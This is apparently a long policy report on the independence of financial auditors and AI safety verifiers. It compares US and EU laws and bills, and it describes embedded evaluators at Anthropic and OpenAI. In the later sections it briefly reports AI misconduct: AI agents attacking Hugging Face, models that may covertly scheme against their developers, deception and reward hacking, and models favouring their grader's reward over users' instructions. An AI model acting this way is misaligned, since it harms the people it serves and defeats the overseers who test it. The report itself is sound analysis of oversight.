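*To Hide Behind the Mask of Mandates* uses Lennox's approach to estimate which companies would have preferred the auditor the rules gave them. Companies forced to keep an auditor they probably wanted to keep were more likely to receive clean opinions, and their accounts contained more irregularities. They were also more likely to stay with that auditor once they were free to leave. Companies forced to change auditors when they probably wanted to change gained no such advantage.

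Another Korean study, by Lee and colleagues, found that compulsory retention reduced opinion shopping overall and that rotation increased it. Both findings about retention could be right, since a ban on changing auditors stops many companies from shopping but lets those with a lenient auditor keep it. Rotation may lead more companies to shop, but with little success, because an unfamiliar auditor's opinion is harder to predict.

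The United States has twice considered requiring companies to rotate audit firms. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act ordered a study, and in 2003 the Government Accountability Office, Congress's investigative agency, concluded that mandatory rotation might not be the most efficient way to protect auditor independence, given its cost and the loss of the auditor's knowledge of the client. The audit regulator raised the idea again in 2011. Many companies and audit firms objected, and in 2013 the House of Representatives voted 321 to 62 to forbid the regulator from requiring rotation. The bill never became law, but the regulator dropped the idea in 2014.

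### Inspecting the audit firms

That regulator is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a nonprofit body that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act created and the SEC oversees. Before it existed, audit firms reviewed one another's work.

Those earlier reviews did influence clients. Hilary and Lennox (2005) found that audit firms gained a net 3.5% in clients after a clean review and lost 6.8% after a seriously critical one. If most companies had wanted lenient auditors, we would expect the opposite. Many companies seem to value an auditor that investors trust, and those shopping for a lenient one seem to be a minority.

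The PCAOB inspects audit firms every year if they have more than 100 listed clients, and most others at least once every three years. It chooses some audits because they look risky and others at random. Its inspectors examine parts of each audit by reading the auditor's files and questioning its staff. They don't redo the audit, so these inspections are a weaker test than Gujarat's back-checks.

In its 2024 inspections, the PCAOB found that auditors had not gathered enough evidence for their opinions in 39% of the audits it examined, down from 46% the year before. For the Big 4's American firms, the figure fell from 26% to 20%. These rates don't describe audits in general, because the board picks risky ones to inspect. A company's accounts may have been correct even where its audit was poor.

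Inspections seem to identify the firms that attract shoppers. The goodwill study found that audit firms with more such clients were more likely to receive inspection findings about goodwill, according to the Catholic University of America. But inspections may not reduce shopping for long. The American Accounting Association reports that opinion shopping fell sharply from 2004 to 2006, soon after the PCAOB began work, and then returned to its earlier level.

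Part of the problem may be that the public sees only some of what the inspectors find. The PCAOB doesn't name the companies whose audits it criticises. It also withholds its criticisms of an audit firm's quality controls for a year, and never publishes them if the firm fixes the problems in that time. This gives firms a good reason to improve, but it deprives investors and honest clients of information they could use to judge an auditor.

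The board's strongest penalty is to revoke a firm's registration. The SEC's *Financial Reporting Manual* (2017) treats accounts audited by an unregistered firm as "not audited". If a firm loses its registration, its clients generally need another auditor to redo any past audits they want to include in new filings. They must also disclose the revocation when they report the change of auditor. A company that picks a bad auditor therefore risks paying for the same audit twice. The penalty would be hard to use against a very large firm, though, as with the largest classification societies.

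Congress nearly abolished the PCAOB in 2025. The House passed a budget bill that would have transferred the board's work to the SEC, but the Senate parliamentarian found that the provision broke the rules for budget bills. The final law left the provision out, and the board entered 2026 with its inspection powers intact.

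## What AI laws and bills say about hiring and dismissing a verifier

California's two new verifier laws and the July 2026 version of the FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, let an AI developer choose and pay its own safety verifier. Listed companies in the United States must announce a change of auditor within four business days, but none of the three sets such a deadline for a change of verifier. The EU's AI Act requires certifiers to warn one another about refusals, but it doesn't require certification for the general-purpose models that the FRONTIER Act covers.

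### The rules so far

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed both state laws on 9 September 2026. SB 813 lets the state designate expert auditors as independent verification organisations (IVOs), but no developer has to hire one. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. The state's Government Operations Agency, though, has until 1 January 2028 to write the criteria for designation.

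The other law creates a public register of AI auditors. After 1 January 2029, under the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), anyone must register before selling an audit of the controls a company needs to comply with state AI law. Registration mostly involves paying a fee and supplying information, so it shows much less about an auditor's ability than designation as an IVO would.

SB 813 became law, although some commentary, including AI Frontiers, reports that it failed. AI Frontiers describes a version that would have shielded developers from lawsuits if they met the standards of a private organisation accredited by the state's attorney general. In a later version, which the Assembly's privacy committee analysed in July, a seven-member state commission would have written the standards. The final law includes neither the shield nor the commission.

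Representative Jay Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July, and its sponsors were three Republicans and three Democrats, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). The bill went to two House committees. His Democratic co-author, Lori Trahan, released a summary of an updated version on 19 November, in a press release carried by Targeted News Service. Obernolte has not formally joined the revised bill, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). The revised bill still relies on IVOs and sets no binding federal safety standards.

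Two rival proposals appeared at the start of December. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December (Targeted News Service). It would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, and it also relies on independent verification organizations, or IVOs (Hashim et al.). The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican in the House, would instead put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies used or released them.

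The SAFE AI Act would therefore leave developers no private verifier to shop for. Its evaluators could still be captured, since someone who works every day among a company's engineers may come to share their views or want a job there. Most of the Act's measures would not start for 18 months. None of the three proposals has become law, and any bill that Congress hasn't passed before its current term ends in January 2027 will have to be reintroduced.

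The White House may act before lawmakers do. Hashim and colleagues report that its SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors. A company that has to find an auditor within weeks will probably hire one it already knows.

Other states are at different stages:

- Connecticut has enacted a pilot scheme that lets its consumer-protection department approve up to five IVOs, according to AI Frontiers. Their certificates would help a company in court without fully protecting it.
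- Virginia told a legislative commission to study whether to create a framework for IVOs and, if so, whether to license them. The study was due on 1 November 2026. The Virginia General Assembly's *An Act to direct the Joint Commission on Technology and Science* (2026) lists what the commission must consider, including risk metrics, other states' practices and cost. The list doesn't mention who should choose or pay the verifiers.
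- Illinois has enacted a frontier AI law. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups it with laws in California and New York that deal with transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

The July version of the FRONTIER Act would have overridden some of these laws. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary posted on the forum LessWrong, notes that the sponsor's summary listed Illinois's SB 315 among them. None of the three current federal proposals would override stronger state laws, so a developer might eventually have to satisfy both a federal scheme and a state one.

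The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, uses notified bodies like those that certify medical devices. But most companies that sell "high-risk" AI, such as software for sorting job applications, may assess it themselves. Companies need a notified body mainly for AI in products that already require one, such as many medical devices, and for some biometric systems, such as facial recognition. Sellers of biometric systems can usually avoid using one by following official technical standards in full, if such standards exist.

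These duties have not started yet. An amendment moved them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. (The National Law Review reported the new dates in July 2026, in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*.)

### The terms compared

| | SB 813 | AB 1405 | FRONTIER Act, July version | EU AI Act, biometric systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
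| Who picks the verifier? | The developer, if it wants an audit | The company being audited | The developer, from the licensed IVOs | The company selling the system, except for police, immigration and asylum uses |
| Who pays? | The developer, at market rates that don't depend on the result | The company, a "reasonable" amount | The developer | The company |
| Who sees the report? | No rule for individual audits | The company | The government and developer at once, and the public in redacted form | The company; authorities and other notified bodies learn of refusals |
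| What happens if the engagement ends early? | No notice required | No notice required | No notice required | No notice of a withdrawn application required |
| Is there rotation? | No | No | No | No |
| How does a verifier lose its licence? | The state can end its designation, for example over conflicts of interest | The state can remove it for a violation, after a chance to put things right | The government must revoke it in several cases, including if verified models fail | The national authority can suspend or withdraw its designation |
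| Is the verifier liable? | No special rule | No special rule | Immune, except for wilful misconduct that causes death or serious injury | National law decides; it must normally have insurance |

### Who chooses and pays

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill, would require a "very large frontier developer" to hire a licensed IVO to assess whether it was managing catastrophic risks adequately. To count as very large, a company must have had more than $5 billion in revenue over the previous three years, spent at least $10 billion on AI development, and trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

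Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the bill, points out that under this definition a research company could spend far more than $10 billion and escape the requirement because it had not yet earned any revenue. King also objects that the government could raise the computing threshold but not lower it, even if developers learned to build equally capable models with less computing power.

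The bill sets stricter rules for paying ordinary auditors than for paying IVOs. Developers with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would need a separate annual audit of whether they follow their own published safety framework. These auditors would not need a licence. The bill bars a developer and its auditor from having a financial interest in each other, and from linking the fee to the result. It sets neither rule for IVOs, although their judgements matter more. Instead, a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would have to write regulations on IVOs' conflicts of interest within 180 days.

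SB 813 bans result-based fees for IVOs. This prevents arrangements like the one reporters found at a Czech notified body, whose fee depended on whether it approved the device. But if a developer pays its IVO $5 million a year whatever the verdict and can end the contract each December, the IVO's fee for next year might still depend on this year's verdict.

King argues that competition would keep IVOs honest. A developer wouldn't want one known to be slow or incompetent, or one that charged more than its rivals, and an IVO that did biased or shoddy work could lose its licence. Some developers probably will want a verifier whose opinion customers and investors take seriously, since American audit firms gained clients when a peer review found their work sound. But an IVO can also be quick and cheap because it doesn't check carefully, and the developer may be the only customer able to notice.

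The duty to hire an IVO would begin a year after the government licensed the first one with room for a client. If it had licensed only one by then, developers would at first have no choice of IVO. The government would also find it awkward to revoke that licence, because no very large developer could then comply.

Connecticut's limit of five IVOs leaves more room for verifier shopping. In the first section's example, shopping among five verifiers more than doubled the share of certified products that were unsafe.

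The EU AI Act lets companies choose their assessor, with one exception. If police, immigration or asylum authorities will use a biometric system that needs an outside assessment, a public supervisory authority assesses it instead of a private notified body. The company can't shop for a more lenient assessor, but the authority may face pressure from other parts of government that want to use the system.

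### Who sees the verdict

An IVO under the July version of the FRONTIER Act would send each report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, at least once every six months. The developer could not read a bad report first and decide whether to pass it on. The process would then run as follows:

1. Within 14 days of receiving the report, the developer tells the IVO how it will deal with any problems.
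2. Within another seven days, the IVO gives the developer a signed opinion on whether those plans are adequate.
3. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer sends the Under Secretary its own account, which includes that opinion and names the IVO and the person who led the work.
4. By the same deadline, the developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the report. If the Under Secretary, the Attorney General or a participating state's attorney general thinks the redactions go too far, the Under Secretary reviews them.

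The developer could still argue with the IVO before the report was final. The IVO might call a safeguard inadequate in a draft, then call it adequate with room for improvement in the final report, and the government would see only the final report. But the Under Secretary and the Attorney General could ask for the unredacted report and its supporting material, which might show how the conclusion had changed.

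Under AB 1405, the auditor gives its report only to the company that paid for the audit. The state may investigate an auditor when somebody reports a violation, but the company has little reason to complain about a lenient audit. The best hope is a complaint from one of the auditor's employees. The law bars registered auditors from stopping employees from reporting violations, or punishing them for doing so, if the employees have reasonable cause to believe the auditor is breaking the law's rules.

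The July version of the FRONTIER Act would have let anyone report a serious safety incident to the government in confidence. But *Congress moves at tech pace* points out that the bill had dropped an earlier draft's whistleblower protections, so an employee could have lost their job for making a report.

SB 813 doesn't require IVOs to send individual audits to the state, but an audit could matter in court. If somebody sues over harm caused by an AI system, the fact that an auditor examined the system under a standard identified through the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. That gives companies a reason to volunteer for an audit, but it also gives a company with one bad audit a reason to commission another and show the court only the better one. The injured person's lawyers could demand the first audit only if they suspected it existed.

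### What happens when an engagement ends

Suppose IVO A files a favourable report on a developer on 10 January. In May its testers begin to find ways around the safeguards that stop the model from helping people make biological weapons. The developer ends the contract on 1 June, before the testers have reached a conclusion, and hires IVO B the same day.

Under the July version of the FRONTIER Act, neither the developer nor either IVO would have to announce the change. The Under Secretary would learn about it from B's first report. B must report at least every six months, but the bill doesn't specify when a new IVO's first six-month period begins. If that period begins when the developer hires B, the report is due on 1 December, nearly 11 months after A's last one.

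A's unfinished work might also be lost. IVOs must keep their reports and supporting material for five years after completing an assessment. A never completed its second assessment, so it has no clear duty to keep the notes from May. B has no duty to ask A about its findings. B can demand whatever information it reasonably needs from the developer, but A's testers may not have told the developer everything.

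The bill does protect against some abrupt ends to verification. If A had concluded in May that its January verdict no longer held, it would have had seven days to tell the government and the developer. If it had found an imminent risk of catastrophe, it would have had 72 hours to alert the Secretary of Commerce. A developer that dismissed its IVO without hiring another would risk a fine of up to $1 million a day.

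These duties begin only once the IVO has reached a conclusion. A developer that expects an unfavorable conclusion is therefore better off ending the assessment early, like a device maker that withdraws its application before it is refused.

The bill's nearest equivalent to a back-check is the Under Secretary's power to order an extra assessment at any time, including to check an earlier finding. The Under Secretary could require either the developer to obtain the assessment or a licensed IVO to produce one, but the bill doesn't specify who would choose the IVO. A developer that chose the IVO could shop for that one too. And an Under Secretary who doesn't know that A has left would have no particular reason to order a check that year.

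Congress might not have to change the bill to get these departures reported, because the Under Secretary could require extra information in the developer's reports and make any other rules reasonably necessary to oversee IVOs. The Under Secretary could use those powers to ask about changes of verifier, but would not have to.

California would get even less information about a dismissal. Under SB 813, a designated IVO must report each year on changes to its funding sources that are relevant to its independence. An IVO that lost a client responsible for 60% of its income might have to report the loss, but it would not have to explain why the client left, and the report could come most of a year later. The rule seems better suited to revealing a new funder, such as an investor with shares in an AI company. Auditors registered under AB 1405 have 90 days to update their published information,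 but that information doesn't include a list of clients.

The EU AI Act comes closer to the medical device rules. Article 45 requires a notified body to tell its national authority and the other notified bodies when it refuses, suspends or withdraws a certificate. It must also share information about negative results with bodies that assess the same types of AI system. A company therefore can't hide a refusal from the next body. Unlike the device rules, though, Article 45 doesn't mention applications that a company withdraws before a decision.

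Annex VII of the Act requires the company to declare that it has not submitted "the same application" to any other notified body. This clearly prevents it from applying to two at once. Taken literally, it would also stop a company that left one body from ever applying to another, which seems too harsh if the first was just slow. A company could probably avoid this by slightly changing the system or its documents and arguing that the application was no longer the same. The device rules handle this better by requiring the company to disclose its earlier application.

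For AI in a medical device, the manufacturer follows the certification procedure in the device rules. The gap for withdrawn applications therefore matters mainly for biometric systems.

### Rotation and jobs

None of the four texts in the table requires developers to change verifiers, or verifiers to change the person in charge, after a set period. Under the FRONTIER Act, the IVO's "lead assessment partner" would sign the reports, so the government could see if the same person had led the work for ten years, but it could act on this only through regulations.

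In the bill's favour, the evidence for rotating whole firms is mixed, and a new verifier would need to learn a lot about a frontier developer. The case for changing the verifier's lead person is stronger, because the firm keeps its knowledge of the client and the supply-chain audits suggest that familiar auditors report fewer problems.

Lawmakers weakened AB 1405's limits on auditors taking jobs with the companies they audit. Earlier drafts banned an auditor from taking a job with a company within 12 months of completing an audit of it. The enacted law bans individuals from seeking, negotiating or accepting such a job only while they are taking part in the audit, so they can seek one as soon as they finish.

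A shorter ban is easier on auditors' careers, which matters because few people have the right skills, and some of them may not become auditors if they expect to be shut out of the leading AI companies for a year. But an auditor who hopes to work for the company next month has a reason to be agreeable today, even without formal negotiations or any mention of a job.

The law is stricter about people who move from an audited company to an auditor. An auditor may not assign someone to audit a former employer if they worked there in the past 12 months and had material responsibility for the subject of the audit. It also may not audit a system that it helped to design or run. These rules address the risk that people will defend their own work, unlike the dropped rule, which addressed the risk that the hope of future pay would influence an audit.

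AB 1405 exempts licensed accountants from its independence rules if they follow their own profession's standards, which saves them from complying with two similar sets of rules. As a result, an accounting firm and a specialist AI laboratory could do the same audit under different restrictions. The accountancy board, which may know little about AI, would investigate complaints about the accounting firm.

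### How a verifier can lose its licence

The FRONTIER Act would require the Under Secretary to revoke a verifier's licence if models it had verified failed to achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The verifier could keep its licence by showing that it had reported the problem and recommended an adequate solution, and that the developer had failed to carry it out.

This gives an IVO a good reason to put bad news in writing. It may also encourage IVOs to report every conceivable problem so they have a defence later, which would make the serious problems harder to find.

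The bigger difficulty is deciding what counts as failure. The bill defines acceptable mitigation as enough to make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account how likely and how large each is. Suppose a model will bring $20 billion in benefits and might cause an accident costing $100 billion. On a simple calculation in money, it passes unless the chance of the accident exceeds 20%. An IVO that put the chance at 1% and another that put it at 15% would both approve the model. (These figures are invented, and an official might weigh deaths very differently from lost money.)

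An IVO could give a lenient verdict under a standard this loose without being corrupt, and the government would find it hard to prove the verdict wrong. The Under Secretary could tighten the standard by setting minimum requirements for assessments.

Other grounds for revocation are easier to prove. An IVO would lose its licence if its application plan was materially misleading, if it departed from the plan in a way that seriously impaired its work, if a change compromised its independence from the AI industry, or if its methods became obsolete. Because AI changes so quickly, the last ground could apply quite often.

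Losing a licence would hurt a small IVO less than a large one. Take the first section's inequality, q × V > d × L. If losing the licence is the only penalty and the IVO has n equally valuable clients, then the loss L is n times the value of one client, V. The V cancels out, and leniency pays when

d < q ÷ n

If strictness has a 50% chance of losing the client (q = 0.5), an IVO with ten clients would need to face only a 5% chance of detection before leniency stopped paying. An IVO with two clients would need to face a 25% chance, and one with a single client 50%. (The figures are invented, and an IVO with other business would also have that to lose.)

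Only a handful of companies are likely to qualify as very large developers, so most IVOs would have few such clients. The EU deals with a similar problem in shipping by barring classification societies from depending substantially on one company for their income. The FRONTIER Act would leave how to handle income dependence to the Under Secretary's regulations.

The bill would provide one early warning by requiring the Government Accountability Office to report every year on the number and capacity of IVOs, barriers to entering the market, and threats to IVOs' independence from the AI industry. It doesn't require a count of how often developers change IVOs, but that would fit easily under threats to independence.

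SB 813 is less specific. It requires the state to write procedures for suspending or ending an IVO's designation that consider conflicts of interest, misleading reports, poor records, weak cybersecurity and other conduct that casts doubt on the IVO's integrity or competence. The list is sensible, but its effect will depend on how the state uses it. The state must also convene working groups, including AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, to help develop the criteria and procedures. Those engineers may know the most about testing the models, but their employers have an interest in how strict the verifiers will be.

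An IVO that loses its designation in California could probably keep working, because designation is a mark of expertise that the law doesn't require for an audit. To sell audits of compliance with state law, it would need only its AB 1405 registration, which the state could also remove.

### Whether victims could sue the verifier

The July version of the FRONTIER Act would protect licensed IVOs from almost all lawsuits over catastrophes caused by models they had assessed. The only exception would be a claim for death or serious physical injury caused by the IVO's wilful misconduct. The plaintiff would need clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than in most civil cases. An IVO that had followed its legal duties and the government's rules could not be found to have committed wilful misconduct.

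The bill takes its definition of wilful misconduct from a federal law that protects makers of vaccines and other emergency medical products. That law expressly makes the standard harder to meet than recklessness. Victims of an AI catastrophe would have to meet this higher standard, and Spain could not prove even recklessness in the Prestige case.

They would also have to begin without the IVO's documents, because the bill would block all requests for evidence until the IVO had had a chance to seek dismissal and the court had ruled. Proof of a verifier's intentions is most likely to be in its internal messages, so some valid claims would probably fail at this stage.

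Victims who lost only money would have no claim against an IVO. The bill counts more than $1 billion in property damage from a single incident as a catastrophe even if nobody is hurt. If an AI system carried out a cyberattack that destroyed $5 billion of property without injuring anyone, an IVO that had deliberately covered up the danger would still be immune from the owners' lawsuits.

The usual argument for immunity is that nobody would agree to verify frontier models without it. The damage from a catastrophe could be thousands of times an IVO's income, and many possible verifiers are small organisations. Europe's notified bodies made a similar complaint about paying for their clients' frauds. Victims lose little compensation from small IVOs under the bill, since an IVO with $25 million can't pay for a $5 billion disaster.

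The bill weakens deterrence because a careless IVO would risk its licence and reputation, but not the money it had already earned. Even an IVO that could pay only $25 million would have a reason to be careful if carelessness could cost it that much. The main enforcement section also sets fines for developers that break the verification rules but none for IVOs, even though it bans IVOs from knowingly making false statements in their reports.

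RINA, the Erika's classification society, had to claim a government's immunity in court and lost. The law would protect an American IVO in advance. California's two laws contain no such protection, so an auditor there would face the ordinary rules on negligence and fraud. An injured member of the public might still struggle to show that an auditor hired by the developer owed them a duty of care.

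## How outside evaluators now work with AI developers

AI developers already let outside evaluators check their models under voluntary contracts. In October and November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI also arranged for some evaluators to work inside their companies. Each developer picks its own evaluators, decides what they may see, and can remove confidential information from what the evaluators publish.

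Nobody has documented a developer changing evaluators to get a more lenient verdict. The public knows about documented cases of rushed testing, restricted access and heavy redaction mainly because the evaluators were free to mention them.

### Why evaluators moved inside

OpenAI has let outsiders test early versions of its models since GPT-4, according to its *Strengthening safety with external testing*. But outside tests often took place shortly before release. In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), Apollo Research, which tests whether AI models scheme against their developers, argues that this is too late because a model can do serious harm while only the developer's staff are using it. Much of the risk also depends on the company's procedures, which nobody can examine by testing a finished model.

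Apollo's example is an attack by OpenAI's AI agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The problem arose early in development, so Apollo argues that testing the final version could not have caught it. Apollo hoped to do embedded work itself. After details of the attack came out, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised evaluators "employee-like access", according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Anthropic had just made a similar promise.

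### METR at Anthropic

Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Сизов (2026) reports in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* that six METR staff have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessors. Anthropic encourages its employees to talk to the METR staff as they would to colleagues working on the same risks.

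Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, but it can require redactions in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted information.

Anthropic compares the METR staff to the examiners regulators station inside large banks, but a bank doesn't choose its examiners and can't dismiss them.

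METR published its first large assessment under this kind of access on 5 November. The equivalent of two and a half full-time staff had spent eleven weeks studying how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, drawing on about 15 interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but they would not have been surprised by a figure closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

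Readers can check little of the evidence behind METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to the report, METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could speed up other developers. In response, METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

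Anthropic's redaction rights were also broader here than the October announcement suggests. METR describes a right to redact any non-public information and mentions no set categories. The work began two months before the announcement, so older terms may have applied.

The chair of the House of Commons business committee wrote to Anthropic about the redactions in late November. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, replied that the company could not give the committee the unredacted report. White accepted that "this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off. The stated reason is plausible, since rivals would value a detailed account of how a company speeds up its research. But the refusal means that even a parliamentary committee has to take METR's word for the conclusion.

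### Four evaluators at OpenAI

OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Their tasks differ:

- Apollo Research will examine whether models covertly work against their developers' intentions and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a method that trains a model by rewarding successful results. It can set its own priorities within the agreed access.
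- Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will review the company's internal tests for deception, manipulation and reward hacking (exploiting flaws in the scoring of a task).
- Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will help monitor and debug training. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will also publish some.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the pilot's terms in unusual detail. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) covers the other well-documented pilot, and Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) quotes more of Apollo's conditions.

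| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team and duration | Six people, ongoing | Six people, four months | Staff whom OpenAI approves, six weeks from early December |
| Access | Close to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors | Selected models, training data and monitoring records | A handful of models, selected tests, transcripts and safety documents |
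| What the developer can keep out of the report | Information in set categories | Confidential information, but not a finding just because it is unfavourable | Non-public information, and all results on models used only inside OpenAI |
| What the evaluator can disclose about the limits | Its opinion of the redactions | How redactions affected its conclusions | Which requests for access OpenAI refused, and how the limits affected its conclusions |

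OpenAI can also ask its assessors to delay publication.

The ban on publishing results about internal models is the most serious restriction in Transluce's terms, because Apollo's argument is about those models. If Transluce found that an unreleased model was deceiving its users, it could report this to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which receives the full findings, but it could not tell the public.

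Apollo has more freedom to write about internal use, but a different rule limits what it can publish from employees' accounts. If an engineer tells an Apollo assessor that a monitoring system was switched off for two weeks, for example, Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, perhaps from the system's logs. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours, but it also gives the company advance notice of what its employees have been saying.

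If an OpenAI employee approaches Apollo without pre-approval, Apollo must also involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with them. This might discourage employees from reporting something embarrassing.

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and none could read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that there were no standards yet for this kind of work, that it expected to deepen its relationships with the assessors, and that they could ask to speak to other employees. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

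Mowshowitz is pleased that OpenAI chose credible partners without being forced to, but concludes that the pilots don't meet Altman's promise. That seems right for now. A developer has some reason to be careful, because evaluators can have security problems too. METR reported two incidents earlier in 2026, including the theft of an access key for public models, though it believes the attackers got no sensitive information.

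### What happens when an arrangement ends

Neither Transluce's published terms nor Сизов's account of the METR arrangement mentions a notice period or a duty to announce an early departure. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026), Gyges objects that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has over it. Gyges wrote before Anthropic published its terms, but those terms don't appear to change this. Dismissing METR would now attract a lot of attention, which offers some protection, though it depends on people noticing.

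The Apollo and Transluce pilots end within months, so OpenAI could drop an assessor it disliked by not renewing its pilot. Transluce hopes to follow its pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027, but the two sides haven't settled the details. Transluce will therefore be writing its first report while OpenAI is deciding how much access to give it next time.

### How many evaluators there are, and who pays them

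Six organisations have named roles at OpenAI and Anthropic. METR works with both companies. Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire work with OpenAI, while SecureBio and the consulting company Accenture work with Anthropic. Anthropic is also in early talks with Hugging Face and others. A few more organisations have tested frontier models. In Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI also named Pattern Labs and the American and British government institutes.

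METR has the widest experience, having also run pilot assessments with Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. But its website lists only 27 technical staff. If all six people at Anthropic are among them, one client is using more than a fifth of METR's technical staff.

METR is funded by donations and a small contract with the European AI Office. It has never accepted money from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of frontier developers, but it uses large amounts of free computing credit. In August 2026, METR reported in its *Updates* that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months.

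Transluce is taking no payment for its pilot, though OpenAI covers the computing costs and supplies equipment and workspace. Goodfire has closer commercial ties to OpenAI. The Information, cited by Mowshowitz, reported that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned the offer down. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's new role looks a lot like contract work.

Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic pays Accenture, but said when it announced the deal that pooled or government funding would be better. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years, an average of at least $200 million a year. Developer-funded evaluation could therefore soon be much larger than donor-funded evaluation.

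### Is there evidence of capture?

Fees are an obvious risk to Accenture's independence. One client's fee may not matter much to a company of Accenture's size, but it could matter a great deal to Faculty, the Accenture business leading the work. Accenture also helps companies adopt AI, which may give it another reason to want good relations with developers. Both are incentives to be lenient, but no public evidence shows that the payments have softened a finding.

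Under Anthropic's own criteria, evaluators should not depend on the developer financially or operationally. METR meets the financial criterion more easily than the operational one because it receives no fee from the developer but could lose its access.

The computing credits are probably a minor problem. METR used $400,000 in OpenAI credits for one incident investigation, which is less than 1% of what it raised in six months, so it could have paid for them. It can't buy access, however, and it gets much of its access from one company. Its updates page lists ten reviews or tests of particular developers' models and safety practices between October 2025 and early November 2026, seven concerning Anthropic and three concerning OpenAI. If METR lost access to Anthropic, it would lose most of this work, and there are too few other frontier developers to replace it easily.

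So far METR has been willing to disagree with Anthropic in public. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

METR also questioned Anthropic's wording. In its public report in August, the company said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version called a figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. Making this point required access to the private report, and a captured evaluator probably would not have made it. Still, both disagreements were about how to interpret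 a risk that METR and Anthropic agreed was low. Nobody yet knows what would happen if METR concluded that a valuable model was too dangerous to use.

Personal connections are better documented than financial ones. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies" and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties to a client would have to withdraw from the audit. METR says it reduces conflicts where it can and discloses the rest in its assessments. Readers can then discount a report, but they can't tell how much to discount it.

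People with the skills to evaluate AI systems are scarce, so evaluators and developers will often want to hire each other's staff. OpenAI's terms include conflict disclosures and cool-off periods, which normally restrict how soon someone can move between an evaluator and a developer. There is no documented case of an evaluator treating a developer leniently in the hope of a job.

Evaluators and developers often do research together. Apollo and OpenAI have worked together on testing OpenAI's methods for preventing scheming, and Apollo will now assess related safeguards. METR helped develop the idea of tying a developer's safeguards to measurements of what its models can do, and many developers have adopted policies based on it. Both organisations may find it harder to criticise an approach they helped to shape or test. But Apollo's joint papers with OpenAI include results unfavourable to OpenAI.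 One found that, as training progressed, models could increasingly favour what their grader would reward over users' instructions.

A developer's influence on an evaluation is easiest to see in agreements about what the report may contain. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR wrote a private report for each of four companies, then wrote the public version after the companies had approved the non-public information it could disclose. Evaluators keep control of their conclusions under all the better-documented agreements, so this approval step doesn't prove capture. However, an evaluator who knows that the company will remove certain evidence may rely on weaker evidence that the company will allow, or leave out a point because the report couldn't include the support for it.

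### Evaluators who were rushed or refused

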